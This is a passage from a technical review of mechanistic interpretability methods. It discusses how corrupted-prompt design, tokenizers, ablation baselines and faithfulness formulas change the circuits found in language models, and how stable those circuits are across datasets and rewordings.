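Wang and colleagues also use the name ABC, but for sentences in which three unrelated names replace all the original ones. They patch from these sentences and also use them to compute averaged baselines. Starting from "Nick, John, Nick", the two versions look like this:

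| Source | Corrupted names | Names that change |
|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues | Nick, John, Bob | S2 |
| Wang and colleagues | Max, Fred, Bob | IO, S1 and S2 |

No name repeats in either version. But in MIB's version, everything before S2 is the same as in the clean prompt, so the previous token heads have identical activations at the token after S1. Replacing those activations with corrupted ones has no effect, so a circuit can leave out the heads' contribution at that token without losing faithfulness. Finding no previous token heads with MIB's ABC prompts on a new model would therefore not show that the model lacks them.

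The two versions also differ when researchers patch clean activations into the corrupted run. In MIB's version, "John" is still in the prompt, so patching an S-inhibition head can direct a name mover to the right answer. In Wang and colleagues' version, "John" is absent, as in Zhang and Nanda's experiment with S1 and IO, so the name movers are likely to stand out instead. A methods section that says only "ABC corruption" is therefore ambiguous.

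### How a tokenizer changes the corruption

A researcher may intend to keep the original corruption and still end up with another because of the target model's tokenizer. Suppose IO is "Emilee", which the tokenizer splits into two pieces, and S is "John", which is one token. Each corruption in the first table then has a different requirement:

- Swapping S2 with IO adds a token, so this pair no longer aligns.
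- Putting a third name at S2 works with any one-token name.
- Replacing all the names requires a two-token name for IO and one-token names elsewhere.
- Swapping the first two names keeps the total length but shifts the word between them.

The easiest way to fix misaligned pairs is to put a third name at S2, but the experiment then tests whether any name repeats instead of which name repeats. Dropping the misaligned pairs keeps the original corruption, but only for names with the same number of tokens.

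*CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia et al., 2026) describes a library that automatically builds corrupted prompts from a user's own data. One of its methods replaces a word with another of the same part of speech and checks that the replacement is one token under the model's tokenizer. By default, the library also drops pairs of unequal length. The same settings can therefore produce different replacements and keep different pairs for models with different tokenizers. Another setting pads the corrupted prompt with neutral tokens, which keeps more pairs but adds material that the clean prompt doesn't have.

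Seth and colleagues also distinguish between changes that alter the answer, which they use to find circuits, and changes that preserve it, such as paraphrases, which they use to test a circuit's robustness. They consider answer-preserving pairs uninformative for attribution patching. That is a sensible default for paraphrases, but it is too broad for the indirect object task, where swapping the first two names preserves the answer and still isolates the position signal.

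A smaller pool of replacement names can affect the result even if every pair aligns, because the remaining names are likely to be more common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports structurally different circuits for tokens of different frequency, though the circuits appear to perform the same computation.

Numbers raise a similar problem. With Llama 3, for example, a researcher who wants to change only one token of 1732 has to use 1730 instead of 1701, so the prompts differ only in the last digit. In the GPT-J arithmetic experiment, Zhang and Nanda drew operands from 1 to 250 for addition and subtraction because the tokenizer splits large integers. A model whose tokenizer splits numbers differently would need another range, which would make the sums easier or harder.

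Noise avoids these problems because it never changes the prompt's length and doesn't need a matching name. Zhang and Nanda suggest it as a fallback when tokens don't align or no similar token exists. A tokenizer problem can therefore lead a researcher to switch from replacement to noise, and the switch may change which heads they find.

The amount of noise also has to suit the target model. Suppose the source model's token embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the target model's have 0.3. The rule of three standard deviations gives 0.3 for the source model and 0.9 for the target, so copying 0.3 from the original code would add only a third of the intended noise. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that even slightly too little noise can let a model recover the right answer, leaving almost nothing for a patch to restore. If a name spans several tokens, the experimenter also has to decide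 whether to add noise to all of them.

### Causes that one counterfactual hides

Patching misses some components that respond to the corruption because another component can do the same job. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) compares this to two people throwing rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so someone who tested the rocks by removing one at a time would conclude that neither was a cause.

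Backup name movers are a related case, since researchers can find them only after removing the regular heads. The regular heads usually remain partly detectable because the backups tend to compensate incompletely. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups made up for about 70% of the loss.

This argument is mainly about changing one component at a time, but the choice of prompts also matters. Mueller imagines two components that help a model predict country names, one that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms. On a narrow set of prompts, the two may always be active together and hide each other's effects, but more varied prompts can separate them. Mueller also recommends both removing a component's activation where it is normally present and adding it where it is normally absent.

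A component can also affect a later one without visibly affecting the answer. In Mueller's example, a boulder rolling towards a hiker makes the hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the boulder doesn't save it. Experiments that measure only the final answer can miss such intermediate steps. Mueller demonstrated this in Pythia 70M with a feature that helps continue numbered lists. An earlier circuit, found by measuring effects on the next token, showed nothing leading into this feature. By measuring effects on the feature itself, Mueller found earlier features that detect numbers and increasing sequences.

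Mueller argues that missing a few components may not be acceptable even if it keeps the search manageable, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so the omissions may not be random. Another objection is that effects in neural networks are matters of degree, so a redundant component should still have some measurable effect. Mueller answers that researchers usually apply a threshold in the end, which treats small effects as absent. The name movers that Zhang and Nanda missed show how much a threshold can matter.

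It is less clear how often two components fully hide each other. Mueller acknowledges that no one had yet shown this in a large language model when both components are active at once. Effects usually add up, so each component can still be detected.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) formalizes redundancy by describing circuits as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates. It extends the lesson of the earlier toy circuit to any such combination: patching in only one direction recovers ADDER gates but always leaves either AND or OR gates incomplete. Patching in both directions should therefore find many of the causes that one direction misses.

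The same analysis shows that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness needs only one edge from each OR gate. Two teams studying the same model could therefore keep different edges and report different but equally faithful circuits. Patching in both directions also misses any component whose activation is the same in both prompts. For example, it misses the previous token heads at the token after S1 unless the researcher changes a name in the first half of the sentence.

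## What should replaced activations and scores be measured against?

To test a circuit, researchers usually keep the activations inside it and replace everything outside. The replacement values, called the baseline, can be activations from a corrupted prompt, zeros, or averages over many prompts. The circuit's score measures only what it adds to a model with every activation replaced, so the baseline also determines which result counts as zero. A new tokenizer can make the original baseline unusable, and changing the baseline can change the score even if the circuit stays the same.

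### Kinds of baseline

| Baseline | Replacement | What it removes | What it needs from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Everything, including what all prompts share | Nothing |
| Mean | The average activation over many prompts | What varies across those prompts | Varied prompts, with aligned positions if there is one mean per position |
| Random prompt | The activation from another prompt in the dataset | What differs between the two prompts | Varied prompts with aligned positions |
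| Paired prompt | The activation from the corrupted partner | The changed fact | A partner for each prompt, aligned token by token |
| Learned constant | The fixed vector that does the least damage | Everything specific to the prompt | Enough prompts to train the constant |

Researchers can also combine two of these and average over corrupted prompts, as Wang and colleagues did for the indirect object circuit.

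Whether a connection counts as part of a circuit can depend on whether replacing its activation removes all the information it carries or only the information that varies between inputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this with a tiny transformer whose weights implement a known program. At each position, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection supplies only position information, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with zeros breaks the program, but replacing it with the activation from another input changes nothing.

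An earlier paper had tested three automatic search methods on this model. The methods replaced activations with those from other inputs, but the paper compared their results with the circuit for a zero baseline, so the methods seemed to fail. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score individual connections and compared all three with the circuit for the matching baseline. All three recovered that circuit perfectly.

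In the indirect object task, a zero baseline requires the circuit to include whatever makes the model predict a name. A mean baseline taken over sentences that all call for a name preserves that part, so the circuit only has to account for which name the model predicts.

### Removing information or adding false information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, say a replacement can do damage by deleting information the model needs or by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a model uses one component to tell two inputs apart. If the component's information is missing, the model should give each answer a probability of 0.5. If the component instead holds its value for the other input, the model will be certain of the wrong answer.

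Optimal ablation is meant to minimize spoofing. It starts from the mean activation and uses gradient descent to find the constant that keeps the model's output as close as possible to the original, on average over the task. This constant contains no information about the current prompt.

Li and Janson replaced the output of each attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small, one at a time, on the indirect object task. They measured the damage as the change in the model's next-token probabilities. For the median component, the table shows the damage from the learned constant as a share of the damage from each of the other baselines.

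| Other baseline | Learned constant's damage as a share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% |
| Random prompt | 17.7% |
| Mean over corrupted prompts | 31.7% |
| Mean | 33.0% |
| Paired prompt | 88.9% |

Most of the damage from zeros, means and random prompts comes from the replacement value, since a constant that carries just as little information about the prompt does far less damage. Paired prompts work well because they share most of their tokens, so the replacement activation rarely conflicts with the model's other activations. But they also preserve any information the two prompts have in common.

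A learned constant doesn't need a partner prompt, which helps when names or numbers split into different numbers of tokens. But if each position has its own constant, the positions still have to align across examples. The constant also depends on the prompts used to train it, so two models with different name pools would have baselines trained on different data. Li and Janson acknowledge that the constant might bring out a mechanism the model doesn't normally use for the task, although they consider this unlikely for complex tasks. A component that always carries exact information about the input may have no neutral value.

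The baseline also affects how good an existing circuit looks. With learned constants, the best indirect object circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the one Wang and colleagues found by hand. With the other baselines, automatic searches found smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss than the manual one. Li and Janson take the smaller gap as evidence for learned constants, because a careful manual analysis should have found the important components, but this argument depends on how reliable the manual analysis was.

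### Means when token positions shift

The position-by-position means that Wang and colleagues used work only if each position has the same role in every sentence.

Suppose IO is a one-token name in 60% of the prompts, which puts S2 at position 10, and a two-token name in the other 40%, which puts S2 at position 11. In that 40%, position 10 holds the comma before S2. If a feature of a head's output has a strength of 5 at S2 and 0 at the comma, its mean at position 10 across all the prompts is 3.

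This mixed mean is wrong for both kinds of prompt. It weakens the feature at S2, where every prompt has a name and a correct mean would leave the feature at 5. In prompts with a two-token name, it also adds part of the feature to a comma. Later layers then receive activations that match neither a name nor a comma, so the circuit's score may fall even if the circuit includes every head the task needs.

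Averaging by role instead of position number solves this problem. Computing a separate mean for each pattern of token lengths also solves it, but leaves fewer prompts in each group. Miller and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues used only about seven prompts per template, and that the circuit's score rises steadily with the number of prompts in the mean. If the target model's tokenizer splits names in several ways, the smaller groups could lower the circuit's score on that model compared with the source model.

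### Means over a narrow pool of names

A mean can also keep information that the researcher wanted to remove. As an extreme example, suppose filtering leaves only two names, with Mary as the indirect object in 80% of the prompts and John in the other 20%. Suppose also that a name mover head raises the logit of the name it copies by 3, so it normally adds 3 to the logit difference.

The head's mean output raises "Mary" by 2.4 and "John" by 0.6, a difference of 1.8 in Mary's favour. This helps when Mary is the right answer and hurts equally when John is:

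0.8 × 1.8 − 0.2 × 1.8 = 1.08

The replaced head still provides 36% of its normal contribution, although it no longer responds to the prompt. Using each name equally often in each role brings its average contribution to zero. But the mean output would still favour Mary and John over all other names, which matters if the experiment measures the probability of the right answer instead of the logit difference.

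Numbers can have the same problem. If every start year in a Llama 3 dataset begins with the token 173, the mean activation at that token preserves the decade. A component that passes on the decade would then seem unnecessary.

### The faithfulness score

Faithfulness is the share of the model's task score that the circuit retains. Mueller and colleagues use this formula in MIB:

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(N) − m(empty))

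Here m is the task score, such as the mean logit difference, N is the full model, and C is the model with everything outside the circuit replaced. In the empty circuit, everything is replaced. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit scores no better than the empty one, and 1 means it matches the full model.

In this invented example, the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit has 3. Only the empty circuit's value changes:

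| Baseline | m(empty) | Calculation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours neither name | 0 | 3 / 4 | 0.75 |
| Favours the wrong name | −4 | 7 / 8 | 0.88 |
| Still favours the right name | 2 | 1 / 2 | 0.50 |

The circuit scores 1 below the full model in every row, but that gap is a different share of the total range in each. In practice, changing the baseline would usually change the circuit's score too.

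Miller and colleagues found such a shift in Pythia-2.8B, on a task where the model names which of three sports an athlete plays. When all activations were replaced by their means, accuracy was about 33%, as expected from guessing. When they were replaced by activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%, because the replacements favored a wrong answer. If a circuit had an accuracy of 60% and the full model 100%, the circuit's faithfulness would be 0.40 measured against the mean baseline and 0.60 measured against the other-prompt baseline.

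Some papers divide m(C) by m(N) without subtracting the empty circuit's value, which is how Wang and colleagues got their 87%. This matches the formula with subtraction only if the empty circuit scores zero. A replication therefore needs to use the same formula and baseline as the original.

### When the target model barely does the task

Like the normalised patching score, faithfulness becomes unstable when its denominator, m(N) − m(empty), is close to zero. The table uses an assumed score of 0 for the empty circuit and an assumed error of ±0.2 in the circuit's logit difference.

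| Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 4.2 | 1.05 |
| 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −1.00 |

A tokenizer can put a capable model in this position, as it did with Llama-3-8B on the original greater-than prompts. A faithfulness score on those prompts would have been weak evidence of how the model compares years.

Some published faithfulness scores fall far outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70M that processes one type of temporarily ambiguous sentence. A circuit in a Gemma model for another type scored 0.07. The paper suggests that the Gemma circuit left out too many features. Readers can't tell from the ratio alone whether that is the reason or the denominator is small, so it helps to report m(C), m(N)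 and m(empty) separately.

### One circuit with many scores

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier papers and found that no two were the same. They then retested the indirect object circuit, changing one part of the method at a time.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace the connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use activations from single corrupted prompts instead of means | Lower |
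| Replace at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the mean | Higher |
| Use only prompts that mention the subject first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%, compared with the original 87%. When Miller and colleagues replaced connections and used the circuit's own token positions, the median score was well over 100%. This is troubling because, as they note, that version most closely matches the original hypothesis, which specified both connections and positions. The difference between single prompts and means was statistically significant when they replaced whole heads, but not when they replaced connections.

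Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts. They recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

Tokenizer problems can force several of these changes at once. A researcher whose prompts no longer align might replace activations at every position and switch from means to another baseline. If the circuit's score then fell from 87% to 60%, the drop could come entirely from the change in method. The best check is to rerun the experiment on the source model with the new method.

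Later work has adopted parts of this advice. MIB cites the paper and gives everyone the same corrupted prompts and scoring formula. But in 2025, Mueller and colleagues still described circuit metrics as largely unstandardized.

### Extreme scores on single prompts

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that the most extreme scores usually come from the formula used to compute them rather than from a bad circuit. Their main example is subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the model must produce a plural verb after a plural subject. The corrupted prompt makes the subject singular.

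Wu and colleagues measured unfaithfulness, |1 − f|, where 0 is best. For one prompt, it was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 connections but rose to about 80 with a larger circuit. They had found a separate circuit for each prompt, so the increase can't be due to an average circuit fitting this prompt badly.

Prompts with very high unfaithfulness tended to have a full-model effect close to zero, but the raw difference between the circuit's output and the full model's tended to be smaller on these prompts. Both trends largely held in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on the subject–verb agreement, indirect object and greater-than tasks.

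Division by a small number only partly explains this. When the effect was small, importance was also spread more evenly over the model's connections, so a circuit of a given size captured a smaller share of the total importance. On prompts with a larger effect, the most important connections contributed much more, while the others changed little. If the same pattern holds between models, a target model that does the task weakly will need a larger circuit to reach the same faithfulness. Wu and colleagues compared prompts within a model, so this remains untested.

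They recommend adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing the circuit's total by the full model's. Suppose the full model's effect is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's effects are 3 and 0.6. The separate ratios are 0.75 and 6, which average 3.38. The ratio of the sums is 3.6 / 4.1 = 0.88, because the second prompt, where the full model's effect is small, gets little weight.

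This prevents a few weak prompts from dominating the result, but Miller and colleagues warn that errors in opposite directions can still cancel. It also doesn't help if the target model does the task weakly on every prompt, because the sum in the denominator is then small too. Small denominators are a better explanation for the outliers of tens of thousands of percent than for the wide spread among ordinary prompts.

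### Means and paired prompts in MIB

MIB directly compares baselines across models. Mueller and colleagues scored connections with edge attribution patching, once using the mean activation as the replacement and once using the activation from the paired prompt. They then built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and measured the faithfulness of each.

Two scores summarize these results: the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better, and the area between the curve and 1, where lower is better because the circuit should match the model. The table gives the results for the indirect object task.

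| Model | Area under curve: mean | Area under curve: paired | Distance from 1: mean | Distance from 1: paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.31 | 1.20 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.68 | 1.28 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Paired prompts did better than means on area under the curve for GPT-2 and Gemma, while means did better for Qwen and Llama. A researcher who chose the baseline on GPT-2 and kept it for Qwen would have used the worse one by that metric. Paired prompts did better for all four models on distance from 1.

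The two scores can conflict because they use different circuits. Mueller and colleagues kept the connections that helped the right answer most when measuring the area under the curve, and those with the largest effects in either direction when measuring the distance from 1. Qwen's area of 0.27 is no better than the 0.28 for randomly chosen connections. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they included the whole model would still score 0.25, because the curve would rise from 0 to 1 between the last two sizes, 50% and 100%.

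This failure probably doesn't mean that paired prompts are unsuitable for Qwen, because they scored 1.91 with a more accurate way of estimating each connection's effect. Mueller and colleagues don't report results for means with that method, so it is unclear whether means would still have done better.

All of these circuits were also tested with paired prompts, so Mueller and colleagues expected paired prompts to have an advantage. The comparison therefore shows which baseline is better for finding circuits that score well with paired replacements, not which would do better if the test used a mean or zero baseline.

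One of their other tests avoids this bias. They trained a model to do the indirect object task with a known circuit, then checked how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Means scored 0.78, learned constants 0.77 and paired prompts 0.73. The differences are small and were measured on one artificial model, but they suggest that some of the advantage of paired prompts in the main comparison may come from the matching test.

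## How much does a circuit change when only the prompts change?

Suppose researchers find induction heads in GPT-2 small, then repeat the experiment on another model with rebuilt prompts and find none. The models may differ, or GPT-2 small might also have shown none on the rebuilt prompts. To tell these cases apart, the researchers need to know how much a circuit varies within a single model when they resample or reword the dataset.

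Most studies of this compare circuits by their edges, using the Jaccard index:

J = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges. If two circuits have 1,000 edges each and share 730, the index is 730 / 1,270, or 0.57.

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports how much circuits overlap when each keeps the top 5% of a model's edges. Circuits found on two separate halves of the same dataset have an overlap index of 0.58, compared with 0.026 for two random sets of edges of that size. About a quarter of the edges in each circuit were therefore missing from the other, even though the model, task and wording stayed the same.

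### Redrawing the dataset

Many of these studies use EAP-IG, a refinement of edge attribution patching. Wu and colleagues report that Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that EAP-IG returns significantly different circuits for new samples from the same distribution, and sometimes dramatically different ones for paraphrased prompts.

EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps and computes the gradient at each step. It then multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the edge's activation. Wu and colleagues point out that the activation may change a lot in some steps and little in others. Their own method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in that step:

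EAP-IG score = total change × average gradient

CEAP score = sum of (change in step × gradient in step)

The difference can reverse a ranking, as in this example adapted from their proof:

| Step | Edge A: change | Edge A: gradient | Edge B: change | Edge B: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Edge A changes the output by 2/3 and edge B by 1, and CEAP gives them exactly these scores. EAP-IG scores A at 5/3 × 2/3 = 1.11 and B at 1, so it ranks the less important edge first. Most of A's change happens in the second step, where it does not affect the output.

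Wu and colleagues compared the methods by drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000, finding a circuit for each sample and computing the overlap of all six pairs. They did this for two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models on subject–verb agreement, the indirect object task and greater-than. Circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful. Both methods score edges while the whole model moves from one prompt to the other, but a faithfulness test freezes the edges outside the circuit, which changes the activations inside it.

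Another discovery method, ACDC, removes edges one at a time and restores those whose removal changes the output by more than a set threshold. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran it on three independent draws of data for a copying task, in which the model sees a random sequence such as "A B C D", then other words, then "A B C", and should predict "D". In Pythia-70M, 68–73% of the edges appeared in all three circuits, but in Pythia-1.4B only 21–27% did.

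When tested on data from a different draw, these circuits still had 99–102% of their accuracy on their own draw. A single run of the search can therefore return many edges that another run would replace without losing accuracy, and this happens more in the larger model.

### Rewording the sentence

CEAP doesn't remove the differences between templates. Wu and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts drawn from several templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Random instability in the method would also have lowered the overlap within groups, so it can't easily explain this pattern.

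However, the templates also differ in where the changed noun appears. In "The [noun] from the [nouns]", the corrupted prompt changes the first noun, and an attention head has to carry its grammatical number to END, whereas in "The [nouns] the [noun]", it changes the last noun, which is already at END. Six of the 15 templates put the changed noun at END, and the other nine put it earlier. This difference in position could explain part of the gap between circuits. A researcher can't easily separate the effect of position from that of sentence structure here, because the structure determines which noun the verb agrees with.

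Wu and colleagues also tested whether a circuit transfers between prompts by applying the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" to "The teachers the parent". The two prompts' own circuits were similar in size but had an overlap of only 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form. With the first prompt's circuit, the right form's probability was 0.22 lower. This single pair of prompts doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

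The circuits also varied by template on the indirect object task. That evidence is weaker because the average unfaithfulness of the single-prompt circuits stayed above 0.2, even with 6,000 edges (about a fifth of GPT-2 small's total).

For the greater-than task, the researchers kept the sentence the same and grouped prompts by the tens digit of the start year. The circuits changed gradually across tens digits 1 to 9 instead of forming separate clusters. Restricting the years to suit a new tokenizer could therefore shift the average circuit even if the sentence stays the same.

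### Testing circuits on other versions of the indirect object task

Rai and colleagues tested directly whether a circuit fails on other prompts, since low overlap doesn't show that it does. They made seven variants of the indirect object task and found a circuit for each with EAP-IG, using 600 prompts and keeping 5% of the edges. The corrupted prompts replaced the repeated name with a random one. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 200 new prompts from its own variant and from others. The table gives shortened examples of five variants.

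| Variant | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ABBA | After Mary and John arrived, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| BABA | After John and Mary arrived, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Passive | After Mary and John arrived, John was given a drink by | Mary |
| Three people | After Mary, John and Sam arrived, John and Mary gave a drink to | Sam |
| Letters | After Person X and Person Y arrived, Person X gave a drink to Person | Y |

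The next table shows how well circuits transferred in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The number in brackets is the faithfulness of the circuit found on the tested variant itself. "Two people" combines ABBA and BABA.

| Found on → tested on | GPT-2 | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA → BABA | 0.52 (0.85) | 0.85 (0.99) | 0.86 (0.90) |
| BABA → ABBA | 0.55 (0.59) | 1.01 (0.85) | 0.95 (0.96) |
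| BABA → passive | 0.85 (0.52) | 1.02 (0.88) | 0.91 (1.06) |
| Passive → BABA | 0.72 (0.85) | 0.89 (0.99) | 1.02 (0.90) |
| Two people → three people | 0.42 (0.56) | 0.57 (0.98) | 0.63 (0.77) |
| Three people → two people | 0.68 (0.73) | 0.98 (0.90) | 0.95 (0.93) |
| Two people → letters | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.78 (0.92) | 0.76 (0.84) |
| Letters → two people | 0.60 (0.73) | 0.79 (0.90) | 0.66 (0.93) |

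Rai and colleagues counted a circuit's transfer to another prompt variant as failed if it scored lower than that variant's own circuit by more than the sampling error of the test prompts. Of the 21 pairs of indirect object variants across the three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 3, in one direction for 14 and in neither for 4. Across all four tasks they studied, the counts were 43, 86 and 7.

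When a circuit found on one type of prompt works on another, but the reverse fails, the failure is hard to interpret. In all three models, the three-person circuit works on two-person prompts, but the two-person circuit does not work on three-person prompts. This could mean that the model needs extra steps to handle three people. But in GPT-2, the BABA circuit scores 0.85 on passive sentences, while the circuit found on passive sentences scores only 0.52 on those same sentences. The search on passive prompts must have missed useful edges, so the passive circuit's failure on BABA may come from a poor search rather than a separate mechanism.

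The criterion also treats higher faithfulness as better even above 1. In Qwen, the BABA circuit scores 0.91 on passive sentences and counts as failing because the passive circuit scores 1.06, although both are almost equally close to the full model. The error estimate redraws only the test prompts, so it leaves out the variation from finding the circuit on a different sample. The overlap of 0.58 between halves suggests that this variation could matter.

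The evidence of a real difference is strongest for the letters, because transfer failed in both directions in all three models. Overlap was also low, at 0.30 in GPT-2, 0.38 in Llama and 0.39 in Qwen. Rai and colleagues repeated the test in GPT-2 by patching each edge directly, without gradients, and transfer was again poor in both directions (0.62 against 0.90, and 0.65 against 0.94).

This variant resembles a problem that a new tokenizer can cause. "Person X" and "Person Y" are like two names that share a first token, and the prompt already supplies that token before the model answers. A model could find the answer by looking for what followed "Person" earlier. If a tokenizer splits "Martin" into "Mart" and "in", and "Martha" into "Mart" and "ha", the model might similarly look for what followed "Mart", although nobody in these studies tested split names.

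### Prompts in which both names repeat

Wang and colleagues described the indirect object circuit as finding the repeated name, suppressing it and returning the other name. This procedure would fail if both names were repeated, for instance if the prompt mentioned that Mary was happy just before "John gave a drink to". But GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" on such prompts about 89% of the time.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the original circuit on such prompts and on a version that mentions Mary three times before the answer. The table shows average logit differences over 200 prompts of each kind, and faithfulness as the simple ratio of the two.

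| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit does better than the model because the test keeps the circuit's connections from S2 to the duplicate token heads but replaces the connections from other names with their means. The heads therefore receive accurate information about John's repetition but not Mary's, and the circuit suppresses John. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to both repeated names in the full model, but more than twice as much to John as to Mary in the isolated circuit.

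Nainani and colleagues then used path patching to look for the circuit the model uses on these prompts. They found the same 26 attention heads as in the original circuit. The original has 110 edges, and the new circuits add 10 or 20 to carry information from the extra mentions of Mary. Their overlap index with the original is therefore 0.92 or 0.85, far higher than in the studies that used automatic searches. However, the new circuits aren't complete, since their faithfulness is 0.77 and 0.78.

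Rai and colleagues made almost the same change in one of their variants, adding "Mary was talking on the phone" before the last sentence. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between the two-person, three-person and phone-call circuits was only 0.52 to 0.57. Both studies used the same model and similar prompts, so most of the difference in their results probably comes from their methods. Nainani and colleagues started from a known circuit and looked for what to add, while Rai and colleagues searched from scratch for about 1,600 edges on each variant. Researchers who extend a known circuit will tend to report more reuse than those who search from scratch.

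### Different circuits or unstable methods?

Wu and colleagues conclude that models use different circuits for different templates, and that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because there is no limit to the number of templates. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues instead that a search picks one of many interchangeable sets of edges, so two circuits can look different and still do the same computation. The two explanations predict different results:

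| Test | If the model uses different circuits | If the method is unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw prompts with the same wording | Circuits stay similar | Circuits change too |
| Test each circuit on the other wording | Both fail | Both work |
| Add edges found on only one wording | They help that wording most | They help both about equally |
| Use another discovery method | The difference remains | The difference may disappear |

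In the third test, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared circuits for copying words from four frequency ranges and a mixed set, in five Pythia models. Circuits from the same range overlapped more than circuits from different ranges, but only by 0.013 to 0.032. The paper then added the edges found for only one range to the edges that all five circuits shared. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy almost as much on the other ranges (by 0.733) as on their own (by 0.756), while the same number of random edges raised it by only 0.010.

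For this task, the evidence suggests that circuits differ between prompt sets because the methods for finding them are unstable, but one result complicates this explanation. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits found on common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The paper attributes this gap to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words. Even so, anyone rebuilding a dataset may find that a circuit found with common names does worse on rare ones.

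The letter variant gave the opposite result. Each circuit failed on the other wording, and the difference remained with direct patching. These results are compatible because changing the frequency of the words leaves the structure of the copying task intact, whereas "Person X" gives the model a new cue. Changing the name order gave an intermediate result. Circuits transferred between ABBA and BABA in both directions in Qwen but in only one direction in GPT-2 and Llama, and direct patching in GPT-2 showed the same one-way pattern.

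A high faithfulness score also doesn't show that a circuit implements a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed two different tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box, and searched for one circuit in Llama. The circuit found for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box task, and the one found for the box task alone scored 0.12 on addition. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, and almost all its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits. A single faithful circuit for a dataset with many templates could likewise combine several mechanisms.

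High overlap can also be misleading. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10% of attention heads and MLPs, and they defined the task's circuit as those selected in at least half of the examples. With EAP-IG, this shared circuit made up a median of 88.6% of each example's selection, so the circuits looked very consistent.

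The circuits were not specific to their tasks, however. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Much of the consistency came from MLPs that the models use for almost everything. When Li and Subramani selected individual MLP neurons instead, the circuits became much more specific, but the shared neurons made up a median of only 3.9% of the neurons selected for each example. Whether a circuit is stable therefore depends on the size of the components selected.

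The circuit depends even more on the discovery method. Li and Subramani also used relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. For the same task, the circuits found by relevance patching and EAP-IG had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did, so a comparison that changes both the method and the prompts can't isolate the effect of either.

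### A rebuilt dataset is also a rewording

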